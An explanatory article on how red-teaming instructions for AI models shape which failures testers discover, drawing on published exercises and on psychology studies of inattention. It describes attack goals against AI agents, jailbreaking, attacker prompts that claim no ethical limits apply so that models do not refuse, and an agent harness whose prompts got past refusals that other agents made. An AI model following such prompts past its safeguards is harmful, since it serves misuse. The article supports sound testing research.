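# How written testing instructions bias which model failures get discovered

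## What are testing instructions, and how could they decide what is found?

Red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that its developer can record the failures and fix them. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes it as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to military war games, in which a red team thought like the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Computer security specialists adopted the practice to simulate break-ins. AI developers later adopted it too, especially for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

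A tester is a person who probes the system, and a red teamer is a tester who probes it adversarially. Some testers work for the developer. Others are outside specialists in fields such as biology or law, online workers paid by the task, or members of the public. OpenAI has brought in outside experts since 2022, beginning with its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a testing company, lists 19 public red-teaming competitions. Developers also have AI models write attacks in bulk, but a person still drafts their starting prompt, so the wording of instructions matters for automated testing too.

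According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's goals for red teaming include discovering new risks and stress-testing existing safeguards. Red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech features, for example, found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A developer looking for unexpected failures like this has reason to let testers choose what to try, while a developer checking whether a particular safeguard holds has reason to tell every tester to attack it.

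### What the instructions contain

Testing instructions are written text that tells testers their goal, what to look for, what they may do and how to report. They may also describe the model, its safeguards and the interface testers use. They range from a single line to several hundred words. Three parts most directly affect which failures testers find. The sample sentences below are invented.

A *harm category* is a named kind of failure that testers are told to look for, such as hate speech or privacy leaks. For privacy leaks, the instruction might be "Try to get the assistant to reveal a private person's home address." The list of categories usually starts from what the developer already expects. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams generally set the first priorities, based on early test results and expected capabilities, and that outside experts then refine or widen them.

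A *scope limit* is a rule that excludes some systems, topics, languages, methods or durations from the test, such as "Write in English only, and end each conversation after ten messages." There are often good reasons for these rules, including complying with the law, staying within budget and sparing testers hours of reading disturbing material.

A *rubric* is the set of written criteria for deciding whether a response is a failure and scoring its severity, for example, "Count a response as a failure only if a reader could act on it without further research." The criteria may also be fixed lines that the system must not cross. Red teamers using NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, for instance, had the task of making an application break preset "redlines".

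### Guided and open-ended testing

In guided testing, the instructions specify the harm, topic, group or steps to try. In open-ended testing, they give a broad goal and let the tester choose the topic and method. Most real exercises fall between the two.

Software engineers make a similar distinction. In exploratory testing, the tester designs tests while running them. In test-case-based testing, also called scripted testing, the tester follows cases that someone wrote earlier. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Exploratory Testing* against treating these as the only two options. They describe five levels, each of which adds something to the tester's instructions and so leaves less room to explore. The table pairs these levels with invented instructions for testing a chatbot.

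| Level | What the tester receives | Invented chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | The system to test and nothing else | "Here is the chatbot." |
| High exploration | One or more broad goals | "Find responses that could hurt someone." |
| Medium exploration | Goals plus restrictions, such as risks to focus on or a method to use | "Find responses that could hurt a teenager, starting with advice on dieting." |
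| Low exploration | Goals, restrictions and steps to follow, with some choice of test data | "Pose as a 14-year-old, ask about dieting, then ask for a daily calorie limit." |
| Fully scripted | Both the steps and the test data | A list of exact messages to send, in order |

An exercise can be loose in one respect and strict in another. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving red teamers open-ended instructions when the aim is to understand new risks, but also asking them to document their findings, usually in a specific format. A tester may then explore topics freely but still have to fit each discovery into a form designed for other kinds of discoveries.

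### What "bias" means here

Testing instructions bias a test when the failures that testers record differ systematically from the failures the system has. "Bias" in this sense does not imply prejudice. Chance also produces mismatches, since any small test misses some failures at random, but a larger test will miss fewer of them. Adding more testers does not correct bias in the same way, because a second team working from the same instructions will tend to overlook the same failures as the first.

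Medical researchers know of a similar problem. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* defines the term as a distortion that arises when the way data is collected makes some members of a population more likely to be included than others. In one of its examples, a hospital may record a cyclist's minor facial injury because the rider came in with a head injury, while a rider with the same facial injury and no head injury may never see a doctor. A count of facial injuries from hospital files would then depend partly on which riders had also hurt their heads.

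A further difficulty with AI systems is that no one can look up a full list of their failures. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that harmfulness is constructed through choices about prompts, categories and metrics, and that testers do not simply discover it as a fixed thing. This is a fair objection to any claim that a test has captured all of a system's failures. Talk of bias still makes sense, however, if one first sets a standard, such as any response that the developer would agree to repair on seeing it. One can then ask whether failures that meet the standard equally well are equally likely to be recorded.

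A *failure type* is a distinct way in which the system goes wrong. Forty conversations in which a chatbot insults the same religious group in the same manner are forty instances of failure but perhaps only one type. *Coverage* is how much of the range of possible failure types a test has tried, so a test can produce many findings and still have poor coverage. A *blind spot* is a failure type that the test was unlikely to find because of its set-up.

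### Four stages between a failure and the record

A failure is recorded only if a tester tests the area where it occurs, elicits it, notices it and reports it in a form that counts as a finding. Instructions can affect each of these steps.

Harm categories in the instructions draw testers towards some topics, which leaves fewer conversations for others. Scope limits can rule out some failures entirely. If testers may write only in English, they won't find a failure that occurs only in Swahili, however skilled they are.

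A tester on the right topic still has to find a wording that makes the system fail. Instructions can help by suggesting strategies or giving worked examples of attacks, but they can also rule out the method needed to produce a failure. For example, some failures may appear only after a long exchange, so a ten-message limit prevents testers from finding them even when the topic is in scope.

Testing instructions can affect which failures a tester notices. For example, a chatbot might politely decline a tester's attempt to provoke hate speech but add a wrong dose for a common medicine. A tester who is looking for slurs may miss the wrong dose, even though it is on the screen. Psychologists have studied such lapses for decades. A tester without specialist knowledge may also miss the error because they don't know the right dose.

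*Reporting it in a form that counts.* A tester who does notice the dose may find no suitable heading in the reporting form, or may decide that it falls outside the rubric and move on. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a report commonly includes pairs of prompt and response, or whole conversations, along with a category and a risk level. This format can make some failures hard to report. If a chatbot suggested slightly lower salaries to women than to men, for example, no single answer would look wrong, and the failure would show only when someone compared many conversations. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that after a report is submitted, staff must determine whether the example falls under an existing policy, whether it violates that policy, or whether they need a new one.

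The chain has a precedent in software testing, a model with the steps reach, infect, propagate and reveal. According to *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023), a test must reach the defective line of code, the line must put the program into an incorrect state, the error must spread to the program's final state, and the tester must be able to observe it there. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits Li and Offutt with adding the last step later. The parallel is loose because a language model usually has no single defective line to reach, and whether its answer is wrong is often a matter of judgement. Noticing and reporting therefore probably matter more than they do for ordinary programs.

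### A worked example with invented numbers

The expected number of reports is the number of conversations multiplied by the rate at each stage, where each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage. Moderate differences in the rates at several stages can therefore produce a very large difference in the number of reports.

The figures in this example are invented. A team holds 1,000 conversations with a chatbot that has two failures. The instructions name one of them as a harm category and do not mention the other. A tester who tries to elicit either failure succeeds one time in ten.

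| Stage | Listed failure | Cases left | Unlisted failure | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester goes where it occurs | 20% | 200 | 1% | 10 |
| Tester elicits it | 10% | 20 | 10% | 1 |
| Tester notices it | 90% | 18 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Tester reports it in a form that counts | 90% | 16.2 | 40% | 0.2 |

The team files about 16 reports of the listed failure and 0.2 of the unlisted one, or one report of the unlisted failure for every five such exercises. The instructions alone cause this 81-fold gap, because the system and its testers are the same in both columns and the two failures are equally easy to produce. The first stage contributes a factor of 20, the third 1.8 and the fourth 2.25. If the conversations are independent, the exercise has about an 82% chance of producing no reports of the unlisted failure.

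Ranking problems by counts like these can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the developer has already trained the chatbot against the listed harm, so that attempts to elicit it now succeed only one time in a hundred. The expected number of reports falls to 1.6, which is still eight times the number for the unlisted failure. A developer who used this ranking would fix the listed harm first, although the unlisted failure is now ten times easier to produce.

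The team may still have been right to include the list. If the listed failure is help with making a weapon, the developer may need 200 conversations on it. Spreading 1,000 conversations evenly over 100 topics would leave only ten for each. At a success rate of one in ten, testers would elicit an average of one failure per topic, and they might not notice or report it. Real rates also depend on much besides the instructions, including the testers' expertise, the time they have and the version of the model they test.

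### Reading "few harms found"

People outside the test team usually see only the reported results. A model card is a short public document in which a developer describes a model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) is a typical example. Its section on human red teaming says that specialist teams outside the development group tested the model, that it met the launch thresholds for child safety, and that it performed similarly to its predecessor on content safety. The section doesn't include the instructions the specialists worked from or the number of conversations they held. Regulators also depend on developers' accounts. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, signatories report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market. Signatories also commit to some open-ended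 testing to look for unexpected behaviours.

A low count in such a document may mean that the system seldom fails, that testers seldom looked where it fails, or that they saw failures but had no way to get them counted. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when testers find few harms in a domain, the result reflects their instructions as well as the model, and that no exercise can show that a system is free of harms that nobody asked testers to look for. It also claims that a success rate published without its instructions cannot be interpreted. That is close to right for a reassuringly low rate, but it seems too strong for positive findings, since a usable recipe for a poison is a failure whatever the testers were told to do.

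Reporting a rate instead of a count solves part of the problem. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a judge, a person or an AI model, scores as having produced a harmful response. In the invented example, a judge who read every transcript and recognised both failures would find a rate of 10% for each. If only the testers' own reports count as successes, the rates are 8.1% and 2%, so dividing by attempts shrinks the gap from 81-fold to about fourfold. Both calculations require knowing that ten of the 1,000 conversations touched on the unlisted failure, which a log sorted by the listed categories would not show.

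## What are testers of AI models told to do?

Feffer and colleagues studied how much testing instructions vary by comparing those in 228 published exercises and methods. Of these, 38 use human testers, and in the other 190 AI models write the attacks. Feffer and colleagues note that earlier reviews catalogued attack methods but did not examine the instructions behind them.

The team started with the works covered in three of those reviews, searched four scholarly databases for "red-teaming" and "automated red-teaming", and followed references until they found nothing new. They excluded stock jailbreaks (fixed wordings that get past a model's safeguards), attacks that manipulate a model's internals without a prompt or extra training, and red teaming in other fields, such as computer security.

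Three authors then read overlapping batches of instructions, labelled what varied and merged their labels into thirteen dimensions. They discussed their disagreements but did not measure how often two readers would label the same text alike. They also asked an AI research tool to compare the instructions, and acknowledge that it may have influenced which dimensions they noticed. It makes sense to treat the thirteen dimensions as a checklist, since another team might well split or merge some.

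### Thirteen ways in which instructions vary

The request itself varies along four dimensions. *Domain specificity* is how narrowly the instructions define the subject, from any bad behaviour to a single area such as medicine. *Definitions of harm* range from none to a one-line explanation to a list of categories with criteria for each. *Examples and demonstrations* range from none to a few suggested topics to worked examples of complete attacks. *Instruction length* is the word count.

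Four more describe the testers and how they work. *Participant expertise* ranges from no requirement to a professional licence. *Attack target and surface* is the system under test and how testers reach it, such as through a chat window or a programming interface. *Role in workflow* is whether a tester only writes prompts or also judges and reports the responses. *Synchronization* is whether people test together at an event or separately in their own time.

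*Activity guidelines* state which actions testers may take, and *resource limits* cap the number of attempts or the time allowed. Together, they cover most of what a scope limit does. In the human exercises, the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The remaining three affect what testers send back. *Evaluation* is how someone decides whether an attack succeeded, using a yes-or-no flag or a numeric score. *Structural constraints* are required formats, such as a submission template. *Incentives* include wages, prize money and appeals to help make AI safer.

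Some of these, such as synchronization, are properties of the exercise and may never appear in the text a tester reads. The paper's appendix lists 21 of the human exercises as aimed at specific categories of harm and five as open-ended, and leaves the rest unsorted. Guided testing therefore seems to be the norm in published work, though companies' unpublished exercises might be different.

### Five texts written for people

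Feffer and colleagues selected five instruction texts from human exercises and later rewrote them for simulated attacks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote one for the crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Meta's comes from its 2021 project Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the university KAIST, gave the shortest text to 20 people in South Korea. The text labelled "Gray Swan" comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The longest comes from Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a public competition held in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

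| Text | Words | What testers should look for | Help in the text | Main limits in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Anything obnoxious, offensive or harmful | Four example topics | None, beyond advice against chasing profanity |
| Meta | 138 | Hate speech, personal attacks, profanity | A short definition of each | No openly offensive wording; 30 words per message |
| KAIST | 73 | Stereotypes about graduates of regional universities | A pointer to strategy cards | None |
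| Gray Swan | 159 | Security flaws in a computer network | Advice on priorities | No destructive actions |
| UK AISI | 373 | Set kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents | Definitions and some examples | Competition rules |

Anthropic's instructions give testers a broad goal, to "make the AI behave badly", and encourage them to be creative. They list four example topics, then ask testers to "make up your own". They discourage one easy way to succeed, which is coaxing the model into obvious profanities. They don't define harm, so testers had to decide for themselves what counted. The examples all concern offensive or inappropriate talk or help with crime. A wrong dose for a common medicine would count as harmful under these instructions, but nothing in them would prompt testers to think of medicines.

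Testers following Meta's instructions would probably not record the wrong dose. They had to mark whether each reply was acceptable in a "friendly conversation with someone you just met online", and to disregard factual errors. Disregarding errors was reasonable for a project about offensive language, since it kept testers from flagging every mistake a clumsy 2021 chatbot made. Testers also had to avoid swear words in their own messages, which pushed them towards innocent-looking messages that a simple filter on users' words would miss but that still drew an offensive reply. The 30-word cap left little room for elaborate scenarios.

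The KAIST instructions define the topic very narrowly but leave the method open. They call for diverse examples and conversations of several turns. All the participants had studied at universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans look down on, and had experienced that prejudice. Kim and colleagues offered them optional cards describing six attack strategies, illustrated with unrelated subjects to avoid steering anyone towards a particular attack. Most participants kept the cards open throughout the 45-minute task. They used one of the six strategies, giving the model a prejudiced character to play, in 37 of their 82 attempts. The cards may have influenced that choice, but role-play is also a well-known trick, and no comparison group worked without the cards. One participant skipped the cards and looked up jailbreaking techniques in academic papers.

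Under the Gray Swan text, ten security professionals tried to break into a real university network of about 8,000 machines (penetration testing), whereas the other four texts concern failures of AI models. AI agents attempted the same task for comparison. The professionals could work "as you normally would", prioritising severe flaws and judging for themselves what was worth their time. They could not delete data or knock services offline, but they were asked to document where such attacks would have been feasible. This clause, which has no equivalent in the other four texts, lets testers report attacks they are forbidden to carry out. The group found 49 distinct valid flaws, most of which were found by only one or two people. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of approaches and the size of the network.

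The UK AISI text describes its targets in the most detail. They include leaking confidential data, adopting unethical goals, disclosing forbidden information and taking forbidden actions. The page refers to five categories but lists only four. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports the results, describes 44 scenarios, each with a specific goal, such as getting a calendar assistant to delete all of a user's events for the year. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. They could choose their own wording, but the rules banned them from using automated tools or trying to identify the anonymous models.

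The prizes were part of the instructions too. Gray Swan allotted about 94% of the $171,800 for breaking the listed behaviours and the other $10,000 for "over-refusals", where an agent turns down a harmless request. Other kinds of failure earned no prize. On the main leaderboards, a second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned no extra points, which gave participants a reason to work through the list instead of repeating one trick.

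Word counts understate how much guidance these testers had because they cover only extracts of the instructions. The KAIST participants also attended a 20-minute introduction and filled in a form asking for a harm rating and the reasons for it. The security professionals had a list of permitted addresses, a disclosure policy and a report template. Anthropic's crowdworkers had a separate rule against covering several topics in one conversation. The coding is also rough in places. The appendix lists both the Meta and UK AISI exercises as placing no restrictions on methods, despite the word cap in one and the ban on automation in the other.

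### OpenAI's advice on instructing outside experts

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that each area of testing should ideally come with motivating questions or starting hypotheses about what the risk is, who might suffer from it, and who or what poses it. For structured testing, OpenAI may also specify threat models in advance, which describe who might cause which harm and how.

Some of the sample questions are more open than others. Those on natural sciences cover both where a model's abilities change the risks and where its limitations could be dangerous if people relied on it, so a tester could report either a worrying success or a worrying mistake. The question on violence and self-harm is whether the model refuses to support them. A tester could answer that largely by counting refusals, and might not think to report a refusal so cold that it made a distressed user feel worse. Ahmad and colleagues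 call the questions illustrative and want red teamers to help shape them, which could fill such gaps if testers are involved early enough.

Describing existing safeguards helps people who are trying to bypass them. It may also draw testers towards harms the developer has already worked on and away from harms nobody has thought about.

The software that testers use can limit what they test, even when the written instructions are open-ended. Ahmad and colleagues observe that an interface like ChatGPT's allows more exploration than a data-labelling screen, which directs people to specific tasks. Two groups with the same instructions but different software could therefore test different things.

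OpenAI gives testers both narrow and broad assignments. For its o1 models, it had outside testers check how well the models resisted jailbreaks and how they handled prompts about planning real-world attacks, along with broader subjects such as the models' ability to do AI research.

### How instructions for AI attackers differ

Instructions for human testers usually start with a goal. According to Feffer and colleagues, instructions for AI attackers typically assign a role first, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and then a goal. Many also include a claim that no legal or ethical limits apply, perhaps because a safety-trained model might otherwise refuse the work. Human testers more often receive rules about what they must not do.

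The university network test only partly fits this pattern. The prompt for the AI agents began with one sentence telling them to find, exploit and log every vulnerability in scope. It then told them to stay within the permitted addresses, keep the findings private, and identify disruptive attacks without triggering them. The prompt did not include the advice to put severe flaws first and to use judgement about what was worth the effort. Constraints on AI attackers are probably more common when the attacker can damage something real.

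Wording and set-up can also determine whether an AI attacker does the task at all. Two existing agent programs, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the network task, but the team's own program, ARTEMIS, did not refuse, even though it ran on the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to ARTEMIS's prompts and supporting software. ARTEMIS also writes instructions for each of its helper agents, so a person may have written only the first of many instructions in a test.

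In the PAIR method, one model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another, making up to 20 attempts and receiving a score after each. The definition of success therefore guides the search from the second attempt onwards. Human testers are more often judged afterwards, although AI judges gave them instant verdicts in the UK AISI competition.

Instructions for AI attackers vary more in length. PAIR's exceed 500 words, while a model specially trained for the task may need only the start of a numbered list. About 40 of the 190 automated methods do not state the harm explicitly. Instead, the attacker learns what to aim for from example data or from a classifier, a program that sorts responses into harmful and harmless. A gap in the data or the classifier could have the same effect as a missing harm category, and nobody would discover it by reading the prompt.

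The review's appendix is inconsistent about how often instructions for AI attackers include worked examples. One passage says that many do, and another calls such examples rare.

### What goes unpublished

Feffer and colleagues found that disclosure varies widely. Some researchers publish their full prompts in an appendix or online, while others withhold them to prevent misuse, as Samvelyan and colleagues did in 2024 for an automated method. Other reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. The review gives no count for any of these practices, so we don't know how often instructions go unpublished. It also covers only public reports, which leaves out any exercise that a company never wrote up. Staff at in-person events may also have given spoken explanations of the task that no report records.

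The misuse argument is strongest for instructions that contain working attacks. OpenAI warns that exposing a little-known jailbreak could help people misuse models, and concludes that developers need to control such information. The name of a harm category, such as "privacy leaks", is almost useless to an attacker. A detailed list of the steps in making weapons that worry an AI developer is more sensitive, because it could show readers which steps matter.

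Anthropic published its instructions and also released about 40,000 attacks, partly to encourage common practices in a field that then lacked them, according to the summary memo for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The researchers first consulted academics and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models, who generally thought the release would do more good than harm. They were judging the models of 2022, and the same release would carry more risk with a model that can give expert help in biology or computer security.

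Researchers may also keep material private so that a test stays useful. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a leaderboard built from the competition's attacks and kept private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. Developers could also tune their models to a future test if its instructions revealed the exact scenarios.

Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer might disclose: which model versions testers used and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list does not include the instructions themselves. When instructions are too sensitive to publish, Feffer and colleagues propose describing them along the thirteen dimensions instead. A reader would then learn, for instance, that testers had 140 words of instructions, three defined harms and no examples.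 This would be better than disclosing nothing, but a summary of Meta's text at that level of detail could easily omit the clause telling testers to disregard factual errors.

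## Why does being told what to look for change what people notice?

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice unexpected things in plain view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration (Simons and Chabris, 1999), viewers counted one team's passes in a video of a ball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Hardly anyone misses the gorilla when watching without the counting task, according to Yanai and Lercher's *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020).

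*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people tracked black shapes around a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed for people who tracked white shapes. People therefore seem to filter what they see by how closely it resembles their target. By the same logic, a tester looking for insults might notice a sneering reply more readily than a wrong dose of medicine.

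### Radiologists looking for lung cancer

Experts miss things too. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, abnormal growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who did the same task. Hults and colleagues add that eye-tracking data showed more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

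Radiologists searching for one thing can miss medically important findings as well as irrelevant ones like a gorilla. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists, about half of them in training, to mark every nodule at least 3 mm wide on seven scans each. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, the researchers asked directly whether the scan had shown signs of either. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) had missed the mass and 15 (30%) had missed the lymph nodes.

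Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who missed the mass. Location may have mattered, since the mass lay outside the chest wall, while the swollen lymph nodes lay inside it, nearer to where the radiologists were searching.

To check that the abnormalities were easy to see, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists. This time they asked which abnormalities were present and gave them a list to tick: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings. Only one of the 30 missed the mass, and three missed the lymph nodes.

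Williams and colleagues describe this second task as a broader search, but it was not open-ended, because the list named both abnormalities. The result shows that radiologists find a breast mass when someone suggests there might be one, but not how many would have found it if asked to report anything unusual. The wording of the instructions may also account for only part of the gap, because the second group had less to do. They ticked boxes for two scans, whereas the first group clicked on nodules in scan after scan, with 11 in the last one alone. The list may also have prompted some false alarms, since 14 of the 30 apparently ticked pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues do not mention among the abnormalities in that scan. However, nobody reported a breast mass or swollen lymph nodes in the normal scan.

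An experiment with surgeons more cleanly compares having a narrow task with having none. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, whose work Hults and colleagues review, showed 73 surgeons and surgical trainees a video of an operation. Some counted the movements of two instruments and the rest just watched. A stray swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a stray suture in the middle. Three of the 39 people who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. About nine in ten people in each group noticed the suture. Counting reduced noticing only at the edge of the picture, though it is a more mechanical task than looking for faults.

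People also miss a good deal when they search without a specific target. In a study of 60 patients with known lesions on their MRI scans, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. In another study, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, although the researchers had asked them to highlight remarkable findings. The X-ray was one item in a long case file in an online survey, so they may not have examined it closely.

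In another experiment, telling radiologists which organ mattered made no measurable difference to what they found. The researchers told 37 radiologists that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were either liver or kidney donors, and asked them to report any region that concerned them. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ. They found 44% of the abnormalities overall. The sample was small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. These radiologists also had a broader task than those marking nodules, because they were asked to report anything worrying, even outside the organ of interest.

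Hults and colleagues doubt that many of the 14 medical papers they reviewed measured inattentional blindness in the strict sense, which requires the missed object to be entirely unexpected. Radiologists know that scans sometimes contain incidental findings. Someone who half expects an extra finding is dividing their attention, which may involve a different mental process. The difference doesn't matter to patients, but it could matter when choosing staff, because tests of cognitive ability predict how well people divide their attention but hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. If the same holds for people testing chatbots, recruiting testers with higher cognitive ability would help with watching for several known harms at once, but would help less with finding failures that nobody had thought of.

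### Students with and without hypotheses

The radiologists had the missed abnormality on their screens, but instructions can also affect whether people take the step that would bring a problem into view. Yanai and Lercher gave students an invented dataset of the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people, with separate files for men and women. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then to say whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a waving gorilla, but students could test the three hypotheses without a plot.

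Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses (64%) found the gorilla, compared with five of the 19 who had them (26%). Students without hypotheses were therefore about two and a half times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher report that they were almost five times more likely, but that figure compares odds, where the odds are the chance of finding the gorilla divided by the chance of missing it.

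The study had only 33 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The statisticians Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the data in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They calculated that the results are about six times as probable if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if hypotheses have no effect. The ratio falls to three if the analysis allows in advance for the possibility that hypotheses help people notice it. They consider the idea plausible but the evidence modest, and conclude that the true effect could be anywhere from very large to tiny.

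Testing instructions often end by inviting testers to report anything else they find, much like the final question to the hypothesis group. In this experiment, that question did not eliminate the difference between the groups. Students who had answered three specific questions may have felt that they had finished. Those with hypotheses were also more likely to skip the exercise or give up early, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

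In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected that nobody explores data without a hypothesis. Choosing what to measure or which plot to draw already involves an expectation about what might matter. They compared this to choosing a fishing net, which depends on a guess about the fish. They also criticised the experiment itself, arguing that a gorilla in health data is as irrelevant to a scientist as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Any scene contains countless things that people fail to notice, and experimenters who hide one of them, distract their subjects and then reveal it are behaving like magicians. People who had been asked to look for something unusual would presumably have found the gorilla.

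In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) accept their critics' point that all analysis depends on background knowledge. But they use "hypothesis" to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, and complain that their critics stretch the word to cover all conscious thought. Their experiment was meant to test whether hypotheses distract people, so the distraction was not a flaw in it. The gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step because plots reveal clusters and outliers.

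Yanai and Lercher make the stronger argument about the experiment's design, because both groups had the same data, with the same countless unnoticed features, and only one group had hypotheses. But the experiment measured only how much three particular hypotheses hindered discovery, and none of them required a plot. A question about the shape of the relationship between steps and body mass index would have led students to plot the data and see the gorilla. Similarly, testers could answer OpenAI's sample question on self-harm largely by counting refusals, but a question about tone would make them read every reply closely.

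Felin and colleagues are also right that an open-ended instruction is not neutral, because it leaves testers to rely on their own expectations. Testers with varied backgrounds will probably overlook different things, so the group as a whole may miss less. A group of similar testers could search as narrowly as people working from a list, with no written record of what they were looking for.

### Lists that look complete

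People who work from a list may also fail to realise how much it leaves out. In the classic experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons why a car might not start into branches. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". The researchers asked the mechanics to estimate how many of 100 hypothetical cars that would not start belonged to each branch. A second group did the same using a tree with three branches removed.

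Cars still break down for reasons that have been removed from the diagram. If, to use invented numbers, the first group assigned 40 of the 100 cars to the three branches that the second group never saw, the second group should have put about 40 more cars under "all other problems". In the actual experiment, the second group added far too few. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagram left out. They also found that people judged a problem more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

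Both results are relevant to lists of harm categories. A team given a list of hate speech, privacy leaks and "other" may spend too little time on "other", even if most of the system's failures belong there. If the list splits hate speech into three categories but has only one for medical errors, hate speech may seem to deserve more effort than it otherwise would. These are extrapolations, because the mechanics estimated proportions and did not have to find anything. Their task was closer to dividing up a testing budget or reading the results.

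How to correct for an incomplete list depends on why people underestimate what it leaves out. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. If the problem is availability, people don't think of causes that aren't on the page, and they would benefit from time to think of their own before they see the list. If it is ambiguity, people are unsure which causes belong under "other", and clearer branches would help. If it is credibility, people trust the list because it looks authoritative, and a plain statement that it is incomplete might be enough. Survey researchers have more extensively studied a related problem, which arises with lists of answers in questionnaires.

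### When naming the target helps

In the examples so far, narrow tasks and short lists mostly made people miss things. But naming a target can help a great deal in code review, where a programmer reads a colleague's changes before they go into use. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. One wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and the other protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

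One group received no special instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security and was given a definition of "vulnerability". Two more groups received the same instructions and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 security questions, and the other's had only the seven of those relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

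| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers without the security instruction found 12% of the flaws they could have found, and those given only the instruction found 54%, a rate about 4.5 times as high. Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase in the likelihood of finding a flaw, but that figure is again a ratio of odds. The gain is still large for a few sentences of instruction. Adding checklists to the instruction brought no significant further improvement.

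The reviewers' own explanations suggest why. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the code's readability. Three of them thought that spotting the weak method was not their job. After the security instruction, only one reviewer said they missed the password because they were focusing on something else, and those who missed the weak method usually said they lacked the knowledge. The instruction made people use knowledge they already had, but it could not teach them that MD5 is unsafe.

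To keep the experiment clean, Braz and colleagues had removed every other defect they could find from the code, so they couldn't measure what the security reviewers would have overlooked. Their experiment provides strong evidence that naming a target helps reviewers find it, but no evidence about whether it makes them miss other defects.

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether pointing out one bug to code reviewers makes them miss others. Eighty-five developers reviewed code containing several bugs, and some of them could see an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help people find another bug of the same type but distract them from bugs of a different type.

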